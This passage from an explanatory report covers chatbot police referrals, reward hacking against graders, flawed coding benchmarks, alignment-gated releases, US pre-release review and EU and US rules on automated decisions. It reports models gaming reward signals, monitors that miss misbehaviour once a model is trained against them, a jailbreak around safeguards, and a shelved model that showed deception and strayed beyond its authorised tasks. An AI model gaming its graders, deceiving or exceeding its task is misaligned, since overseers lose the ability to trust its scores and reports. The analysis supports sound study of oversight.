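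### Who is told and who can appeal

A user of auto mode can usually find out that the classifier has blocked something, and can then run the command personally or switch to manual approval. The person affected by a false positive can therefore fix it quickly. But other people whose data or systems the agent damages have no say in which mode the user chooses.

A user whom OpenAI bans can appeal, but OpenAI itself reviews the appeal. In its April post, the company does not mention any appeal against a police referral or say whether the user is ever told about the referral. There is a good reason not to warn a person who may be about to attack somebody, but it weakens once the police have found no danger, when a harmless user might want to correct the record. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. A defendant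 can raise that omission in court, but someone whom the police quietly keep on file may never know there is anything to dispute.

In 2025 OpenAI disclosed its police referrals in the middle of a long blog post about mental health, and many users were furious, as Al-Sibai reported for Futurism. This is closer to Koops's idea of an imperceptible change than anything in the history of auto mode. Much the same software can scan conversations to enforce a company's own rules or to find suspects for the police, but the second use can end in an arrest.

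A referral also bypasses a check that applies to government requests. Under its policy on those requests, OpenAI (2026) requires valid legal process or a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026. In the following three months, the company made more than 200 referrals on its own initiative. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that OpenAI's own threshold for referrals now matters at least as much as the legal process for government requests.

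Canadian officials reportedly discussed a different arrangement with OpenAI, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether to tell the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, argues that limiting access to chatbots would not settle what companies must do when their systems detect alarming behaviour. Outside experts could make decisions about telling the police more consistent and easier to question, though more people would read private conversations. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* cites experts who urged caution about that kind of surveillance.

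Anthropic also reports users to the police. In the commentary *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two such reports within six weeks, one about an alleged threat to the company's chief executive, and finds no published threshold for either.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo points out that it has not committed to including the number of bans, the number of chats it ended automatically or a breakdown of referrals by country. It also has not published how many of the 200 referrals led to an arrest or a charge. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can begin to estimate how often a referral is wrong, although the figures would not reveal every mistake, since a person can be dangerous without committing a crime.

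## Graders and tests that decide how AI models are trained and released

The classifiers in Claude Code and ChatGPT control what people and agents do with a finished model. Companies also use evaluators earlier, to shape a model during training and to decide whether to release it. In 2026, US government reviews began to affect releases too.

### When a grader becomes the reward

Developers build graders to find out how good a model's answers are. A grader can be a language model with a checklist, a program that runs tests on code, or a "reward model" trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers can then use the same scores to train the model, through reinforcement learning:

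1. The model writes several answers to a question.
2. The grader scores each answer.
3. The training program adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.
4. The adjusted model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats many times.

The score is the only information about quality that enters this loop. If the grader slightly favours long answers, a long, mediocre answer will sometimes outscore a short, good one. The next version of the model will then write longer answers, and after many rounds most of them may be padded. This can happen without the model detecting the flaw, because step 3 reinforces whatever raises the score.

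We can write the score as

score = q + e

where q is the real quality of an answer and e is the grader's error. Suppose q and e vary independently along bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. If we take 100 answers and keep the one with the highest score, it will typically score about 35 points above average. Only about 18 of those points are quality, and the rest are error.

The chosen answer is still better than average, so this kind of selection only makes the score overstate progress. A model gets worse when raising e lowers q, for example when padding crowds out reasoning. That is more likely late in training, once the easy improvements in quality have run out.

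Training a model on a grader also makes a high score weaker evidence that the model is good, because the score is no longer independent of the training. This happens even if the grader itself doesn't change. Suppose 80% of good models and 10% of poor ones would score above 90 without such training. A score above 90 would then multiply the odds that a model is good by eight. If 95% of good models and 80% of poor ones score above 90 after training, the same score multiplies the odds by only about 1.2.

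A monitor can lose its value in the same way. If developers train a model until the monitor stops raising flags, the model may have stopped misbehaving, or it may still misbehave in ways the monitor no longer detects.

### Rising scores and falling quality

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recounts a classic 2023 experiment on this problem, in which Leo Gao and colleagues optimised answers against one reward model and checked them with a second that was not used in the optimisation. The more they optimised, the more the two scores diverged. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of later work, the gap grows predictably. Developers can slow its growth by retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback, but each round helps less than the last.

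Researchers have since found similar patterns with other kinds of grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain, to train models on medical and scientific questions. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose reward gave partial credit for answers that overlapped with the right one.

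| Study | Score used in training | Independent measure |
|---|---|---|
| *Rubric Dropout*, medical questions | Kept rising, to 72% | Peaked at 31.2%, then fell to about 28% |
| *Better Call Reward*, early in training | Rose from −0.35 to −0.09 | Accuracy fell from 50% to 33% |
| *What Broke & Why* | Stayed at 0.50 | Accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9% |

In the medical run, both measures improved for about the first 240 training steps, so the rubric was a useful guide during that period. Over the next 360 steps, the training score kept improving while the model got worse.

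The legal model's accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers to 141 questions went from right to wrong, and only 4 went from wrong to right. Its answers also grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. A separate measure of how lawyerly the answers looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, near its maximum.

Developers have a reason to accept this risk. If a reward is pass or fail and every answer fails, they all score the same and training has nothing to reinforce. Partial credit solves this but also lets a model collect points without getting more answers right. *What Broke & Why* recommends a graded reward in which a model earns more points only by getting closer to a correct answer. This is hard to arrange when the grader can only estimate correctness.

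A flawed grader does not always lead to worse results. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a grader that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. An error matters when it favours something that training can increase, such as answer length.

It also matters which answers the grader gets wrong. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that training results depend on how accurate the grader is among the best answers. As a model improves, the grader increasingly has to compare good answers with one another. A grader that reliably separates good answers from terrible ones but guesses among the good ones may be adequate for a progress report and useless as a reward late in training. As with the mathematics exam, evidence that a grader suits one use does not show that it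 suits the other.

People can cause the same problem without retraining a model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a case in which a rewritten prompt raised the measured agreement between a model's explanations and the expected ones from 23.1% to 80%. The model had started to copy the expected wording but was no more precise at identifying defects.

The researchers could detect these failures because they had a second measure that they did not train on. If developers use such a measure to decide which version of the model to keep, it also loses some of its independence, though more slowly.

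### A benchmark with wrong answers

People who use a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, only to compare models can tolerate many flaws in it. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard measure of how well AI models write software. Its 500 problems come from real issues in 12 open-source projects. A model must change the code without seeing the tests, and it solves a problem only if the changed code passes every test.

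OpenAI had three engineers check each of 1,699 candidate problems before choosing the 500. It already knew that tests in the original version often rejected correct solutions. According to its launch post, OpenAI wanted a more reliable version partly for its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking and managing dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Another problem described one bug, but its tests covered three.

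The audit covered the problems that were hardest for o3, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. If two models both fail all 82, these problems don't change how the two rank against each other.

Flawed test problems do more harm when the score decides which safeguards a model gets. Suppose a company adds extra security for any model that solves at least 85% of the problems. A model that solved every fair problem and failed the flawed ones would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, so the company would not add the security. If developers used the same tests as a training reward, they would penalise correct code and teach the model to guess what the tests expect.

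Some models could pass flawed tests because they had seen the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one, it remembered a detail from the project's release notes that the tests required but the problem description did not clearly call for. A higher score close to the 83.6% limit may therefore reflect better memory of the benchmark more than better programming.

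OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. After auditing that benchmark too, it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that passed 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. Some of those tasks had tests that an incomplete solution could pass. The first audit was unlikely to find such flaws because it examined only problems that a model had trouble passing. OpenAI acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are arguments that a model is safe enough to use, and that evaluation results inform its release decisions.

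### Release thresholds and GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies design some tests as gates from the start. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it described a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so even its own staff must wait for the result before using the model. Alignment tests look for behaviour the developers did not intend, such as deceiving users or going beyond an assigned task.

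Thresholds differ between companies and over time. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says it used the pause partly to strengthen its alignment thresholds, and it held back some larger training runs for longer. Days before the announcement of the pause, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

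On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

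OpenAI ran the alignment tests to find out whether the model was fit to release, and its managers evidently based their decision on the results, so this was not function creep.

A planned gate still needs good evidence, and more of it than a test that only informs a discussion. Among other things, it must include enough test cases to detect rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 independent test sessions, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 incidents in ten million real sessions. This estimate also assumes that the test sessions resemble real use.

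The company also needs to set the pass mark before it sees the results. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and a delayed model costs money, so managers would have a motive to accept a near miss. The threshold formula supports a strict pass mark here, because holding back a safe model does limited harm if customers can keep using the previous one, whereas releasing a deceptive model could harm many people before anyone noticed.

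Retesting also raises the chance that an unsafe model passes. Suppose a set of tests wrongly passes an unsafe model 20% of the time. If developers try five unsafe versions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The problem is worse if they train each new version on the tests that the last one failed, because training then rewards passing the tests. GPT-6.2's release would be more reassuring if OpenAI had checked the model with tests that nobody had used to fix GPT-6.1's problems.

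Outsiders can judge little of this unless a company publishes its tests, error rates and pass marks or lets someone else check them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept powerful AI systems on "institutional faith" without evidence that others can verify.

### Voluntary government testing in 2026

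Before 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give a US standards agency access to major new models before and after release. President Trump set up a broader arrangement on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order directed security agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' ability at hacking and other cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to select those partners. The order counts the 30 days to this release, which comes before public release, although some accounts describe them as running until public release.

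The order also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so on paper the benchmark determines which models the government may ask to examine, and no score prevents a release.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company complied by switching both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called it the first known use of export-control powers of this kind.

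Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood the problem to be a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor software vulnerabilities that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models could find them too. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

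Anthropic also argued that no company can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. If that is right, finding one such jailbreak does not show that a model is more dangerous than others. The benchmark in the executive order would not have helped either, because it measures what a model can do, not how well its safeguards work.

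On 30 June, Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls and that Anthropic would start restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026).

By then the government had intervened in another release, with two White House offices asking OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners.

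OpenAI said in its launch announcement that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch.

### An unpublished framework

The administration completed its voluntary framework around the beginning of August and went over it with selected companies, but did not publish it. According to sources cited in Axios's *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

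Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, arguing that disclosing some of them could do "grave damage to national security". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

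Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the descriptions the government had to give of the records it withheld. One record is the framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The first message is from 25 June, the day before GPT-5.6's limited launch and more than a month before the date on the framework, so officials were already clearing partners while they were still writing the rules.

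The remaining record is a draft executive order from May. It is the only document the government identified as covering the framework's legal authority.

### Licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the process is voluntary "in name only". According to its author, Adam Conner, the administration now determines what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early, and when the public can have them. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but thinks the steps together do. He sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every company that later receives a request.

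The threat would not have to be explicit. Suppose a shutdown like Anthropic's would harm a company 20 times as much as a two-week delay. If nothing else is at stake, refusing a request makes sense only when the chance that refusing leads to a shutdown is below 1 in 20. OpenAI received its request while Anthropic's models were still offline, so it had good reason to think the risk was higher than that.

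Conner's think tank regularly criticizes the administration, but others reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of GPT-5.6's limited launch, says the order really establishes an involuntary preapproval system. Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order.

The government's case that the review is voluntary begins with the text of the order, which disclaims licensing and contains no penalty for staying out. The White House contrasts its approach with the Biden administration's, which it describes as top-down, and says it works "hand-in-hand with American industry", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also treats the review as voluntary.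 It warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, which would hardly be a concern under a real licensing system.

Other facts also support the government. Export controls are a separate legal power, and Commerce applied them to models that Anthropic had already released, so this was closer to a product recall than a licence. OpenAI agreed to its delay, which lasted about two weeks. It may have had reasons besides fear, such as wanting the government's help with testing or a good relationship with an important customer.

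GPT-5.6 is nevertheless hard to describe as purely voluntary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch and changed it at the government's request. The broad launch followed the government's approval. Because a different answer would have changed the outcome, the government's view decided when the public got the model, at least for those two weeks. The review had gone from a way to learn about a model's cyber capabilities to a way to control its release.

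The evidence about the finished framework is much weaker, because the best-documented interventions happened before it existed. The claim that the system is voluntary would be supported if a company released a covered model without taking part, or against the government's objections, and faced no consequences. But outsiders cannot easily look for such a case when they do not know which models are covered or which companies take part. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a follow-up article for Lawfare, listed both among the things the public still did not know in October, along with whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

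Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking benchmark could help attackers and would let developers train on the test. But the government could keep the test questions classified and still publish the rules. Tech Policy Press suggests a public screen based on computing power or capabilities, so that developers would at least know whether to expect a review.

If the system amounts to licensing, it lacks protections that licensing laws usually provide, such as published criteria, deadlines and appeals. The executive order gives nobody a right they could enforce against the government. Anthropic, whose customers lost access to its best models for more than two weeks, says it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress sets out a fair and transparent process.

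## When the law treats a score as a decision

The executive order on AI testing disclaimed any licensing, but the review could still work like a licence. European judges have dealt with a similar gap between label and practice in credit scoring. EU law restricts decisions that software makes alone, and a company that only sells scores can truthfully say that its clients make the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that this is not always a defence.

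### Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human involvement.

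Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the Court reads it as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may automate a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view, and contest the result. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

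Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends almost entirely on the words "decision" and "solely". In *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, a commentary that reprints the judgment, Noguera (2024) writes that companies had generally assumed they were outside Article 22 as long as a person took the last step.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is Germany's largest credit agency and holds data on more than 68 million people. It predicts how likely someone is to repay by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. A woman known in the case as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her its data and to erase some entries she said were wrong.

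SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but said the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

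The Court found that all three conditions in Article 22 were met. It held that "decision" is a broad term that can include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The processing was solely automated, because software had produced the score. To assess the effect on the person, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's findings that lenders drew "strongly" on the score and that, when a consumer applied for a loan, a score that was too low led to refusal "in almost all cases". Because the score played a determining role, producing it was itself a decision under Article 22.

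According to Noguera, a bank employee had made the final choice. That did not help SCHUFA, because the Court applied "solely" to the making of the score, not to the refusal of the loan. Among the five links from measurement to appeal, the Court's reading moved the legal decision from the fourth back to the second.

The Court also argued that treating scoring as mere preparation would create "a lacuna in legal protection". SCHUFA would not have to explain how it calculates the score, because it would have made no decision. The bank might have to explain its refusal, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score, so OQ could be left without an explanation from either company.

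SCHUFA could still produce credit scores under the ruling, but it needed one of the three exceptions, and the Wiesbaden court thought only a German law on scoring might provide one. That law regulates how companies use scores but not how they produce them, so the court seriously doubted that it was enough. The Court of Justice left the question to the German judges.

### How much reliance is enough

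The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly" and did not need to, because the Wiesbaden court had already described the banks' practice. Later cases will be less clear, for example if a bank refuses 70% of low scorers.

A high refusal rate, like a low override rate, doesn't show how much the score matters. Suppose a bank refuses applicants with low scores "in almost all cases", say 96 out of 100. If it would have refused 90 of those 96 anyway because of their income and existing debts, the score changed only six outcomes, but if it would have refused only 10 anyway, the score changed 86.

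The Court also did not discuss high scores. If a bank refuses everyone below a threshold but carefully examines everyone above it, the score determines only the refusals, as with parole in Louisiana. The ruling fits this case well enough, since people mostly need protection from refusals, but it leaves open whether producing a high score is also a decision.

A harder problem is that a score's legal status depends on how someone else uses it. In Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), Nathan Genicot points out that the same score could count as a decision if one bank uses it as its only criterion, but not if another treats it as one factor among several. The credit agency has to inform people before it processes their data, so it would need to know in advance which kind of client will buy the score, and the buyers may include landlords, employers and insurers as well as banks.

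Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, however it is later used. This rule would be simple to apply, but it would extend the ban to scores that barely affect anyone. The Fair Credit Reporting Act in the United States takes a similar approach to disclosure by requiring credit bureaus to give consumers their scores and the main factors that lowered them.

Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, argue for a narrow reading of the ruling. In their experience as lawyers, credit agencies' contracts typically require lenders to consider other factors besides the score. They therefore think the ruling rests on "a questionable premise" and does not apply to providers whose output is only one non-determining factor in a decision.

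They are right about the second point, because the ruling depends on lenders relying heavily on the score. But a contract shows only how the agency wants lenders to use the score, while the Wiesbaden court made a finding about how they did use it. A contract clause would be a better defence if the agency also checked whether its clients obeyed it.

### What followed in Europe

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, it has to give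 the information to the relevant authority or court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

An explanation of that kind shows only whether a different input would have changed the score. A customer might learn from it that paying off a debt would have raised the score by 50 points, but whether the phone company would then have offered a contract depends on the company's threshold.

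The first prohibition came from Austria in September 2025. According to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, a consumer applied online to an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. The Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no human was involved. The supplier had relied on a score from the credit agency KSV1870.

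The authority treated KSV1870, which provided the score, more harshly than the supplier that used it to turn the consumer away. It accepted that the supplier's automated check was necessary for entering into a contract, and reprimanded the supplier only for explaining too little. It found KSV1870's scoring unlawful because the company had no contract with the consumer, no consent and no law authorising the scoring. KSV1870 may no longer calculate scores for automated decisions about that person unless the person agrees.

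Consent may not solve the problem. Boardman and Lölfing note that people who refuse would probably suffer for it, in which case consent is not freely given and so not valid.

On 30 September 2025, the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company's software had rejected credit card applications without human involvement. When customers asked why, the company replied with standard phrases. The fine was for the poor explanations, not the automation. A duty to explain is easier to enforce than a limit on reliance, because an official can read the company's letter and see whether it answers the customer's question.

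SCHUFA changed its score on 17 March 2026. It replaced about 250 pieces of data with 12 published criteria, and a percentage score with a scale from 0 to 999 points, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. People can look up their score for free and recalculate it. Someone with no record of payment problems gets 264 points for that criterion, while someone who has just settled a debt gets 100, rising to 152 after two years. SCHUFA called the reform voluntary, though commentators thought the two judgments had made it unavoidable.

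The reform makes the score much easier to understand and dispute, but it doesn't limit how heavily a bank relies on it. SCHUFA has also merged six scores for different industries into one, so banks, phone companies and online shops will all receive the same number. Consumers can now see the score that companies see, but a general score may suit some of those uses less well than a specialised one did. SCHUFA says tests by its corporate customers confirmed the new score's accuracy. About a quarter of the companies that bought the industry scores had switched by March, and SCHUFA will offer both the old and new scores until the end of 2028.

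### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised the proposal for moving away from the general ban on automated decisions. National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have resisted that part. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop the plan to restructure Article 22.

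A later draft, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, kept a less conspicuous change. The change would clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make the contract exception easier to use for companies that deal directly with customers, like the Austrian energy supplier. It would help a credit agency less, at least if other authorities agree with Austria's that the agency needs its own contract with the consumer.

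White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament can start only once Parliament has a position too. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects that in February. Until the two agree on a text, Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply unchanged.

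### A ten-second review

American lawmakers have tried to define in the law itself how much influence a score must have to count as a decision. Their definitions are easiest to compare when applied to a single case.

Elena applies for a job in a warehouse. Software from an outside vendor gives every applicant a score from 0 to 100, and Elena gets 41. A recruiter opens her page, which shows the score and a link to her CV. The recruiter has the authority to invite anyone to an interview, but spends ten seconds on the page, doesn't open the CV, and clicks "reject". The recruiter does the same to 97 of every 100 applicants who score below 50.

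The employer would argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because a recruiter was involved. But under guidelines that EU data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, companies can't escape the rule by inventing human involvement. A reviewer has to be able to change the decision and has to consider all the relevant data. This recruiter considers only the score, so Elena's rejection was probably based solely on automated processing.

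The vendor might be covered as well, since 97 in 100 looks like "almost all cases". That depends on whether the vendor, like SCHUFA, decides for itself how to use people's data. If it only runs the software on the employer's instructions, the employer is responsible for both the score and the rejection. The employer could still try to rely on the contract exception. The same guidelines accept that automated sifting may be necessary when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications, but a warehouse with 200 applicants would find it harder to argue necessity.

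### New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

The city's rules define "substantially assist" more narrowly than its ordinary meaning, which seems to fit Elena's case well. A tool counts only if the employer relies solely on its score, gives the score more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors. Elena's recruiter looked at nothing else, so the tool is covered if anyone can prove what the recruiter did. The employer might say that its policy gives equal weight to the score, experience and availability, and that the recruiter works fast.

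Official weights can also understate a score's influence. Suppose an employer gives a tool's score a weight of 30%, and experience and a written answer 35% each. Under these official weights, the law doesn't cover the tool. But if nearly every applicant gets between 70 and 80 out of 100 for both experience and the written answer, those two criteria together can separate these applicants by at most 7 points. If the tool's scores range from 10 to 90, they can separate applicants by 24 points. The criterion with the lowest official weight would then largely determine the ranking.

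Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and they don't have to tell anyone when they conclude that it doesn't. In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers' websites. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their tools did not assist decisions substantially enough for the law to apply. An outsider cannot tell these employers apart from those that ignored the law, which is what the study's title refers to.

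The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received two complaints in two years, but candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody has told them that an employer used it.

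### California

California's privacy agency adopted rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in 2025, and businesses that already use such tools for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

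Elena's recruiter fails this test by ignoring the CV, so the tool is covered. The employer would have to notify applicants beforehand and tell them on request how it used the technology. With some exceptions, it would also have to let them opt out.

The test depends on how the reviewer works, not on how much the score affects the outcome. If the recruiter opened each CV, thought about it for a few minutes and still rejected the same 97 people because of their scores, the tool would probably fall outside the rules. An earlier draft would have included it, because that draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, such as a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. Separate civil rights rules, in force in California since October 2025, apply to tools that merely facilitate a hiring decision, but they deal with discrimination and don't give applicants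 the same right to an explanation.

### Colorado

Colorado has the broadest of the three definitions. In 2024 the state passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI systems, but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

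Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when a tool's output "materially influences" an important decision about a person. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people, scoring them or constraining the choice. The word "constraining" should cover software that leaves applicants off a shortlist before a recruiter sees it.

Elena's score clearly qualifies, and it would still qualify if the recruiter read her CV carefully and the score changed the outcome. The employer would have to announce that it uses the tool and, within 30 days of rejecting her, explain in plain language what role the tool had played. Elena could correct false data about herself but could not demand a correction of the score. She could also ask for "meaningful human review", which the employer must offer as far as is "commercially reasonable".

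Colorado requires the reviewer to be trained, to look at the available primary evidence, and not to "default to the system output". The ten-second recruiter would fail the last two requirements. But they apply only after a rejection and only if the applicant asks for a review, so the employer may keep the ten-second routine for everyone else.

| Test | Recruiter sees only the score, for ten seconds | Recruiter also studies the CV, but the score still tips most rejections |
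|---|---|---|
| Article 22, employer's rejection | Probably a solely automated decision | Probably not |
| SCHUFA ruling, score from an independent agency | Probably a decision | Possibly still a decision |
| New York City | Covered, if someone can prove it | Covered only if the score outweighs every other criterion or overrules them |
| California's privacy rules | Covered | Probably not covered |
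| Colorado | Covered | Covered |

All five tests probably catch the ten-second review. They differ on the careful recruiter who still follows the score, which is the more common defence and the harder one to disprove. Only the SCHUFA ruling and Colorado's law look mainly at what the score does to outcomes. (The EU's AI Act, which also covers hiring tools, starts from their intended purpose.)

Colorado's new law has a broad definition but imposes lighter duties than the old one. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), it drops the requirements for impact assessments and risk programmes, and the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Only the attorney general can enforce it. But it does void contract clauses that shift liability for a company's own discrimination to someone else, such as from a vendor to an employer or the reverse.

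The law also covers only areas such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits. It would not cover a parole score like TIGER. It excludes fraud-prevention technology too. If courts read that exclusion broadly, an agency could use a system like Michigan's MiDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud without giving them any of the new rights.

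## How EU law handles a gap between intended purpose and actual use

Unlike the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's AI Act of 2024 starts from what a tool's maker says the tool is for. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Apart from AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a system is normally high-risk only if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement.

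Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines the intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider", as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is the party that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service. A party that uses the system professionally is a deployer.

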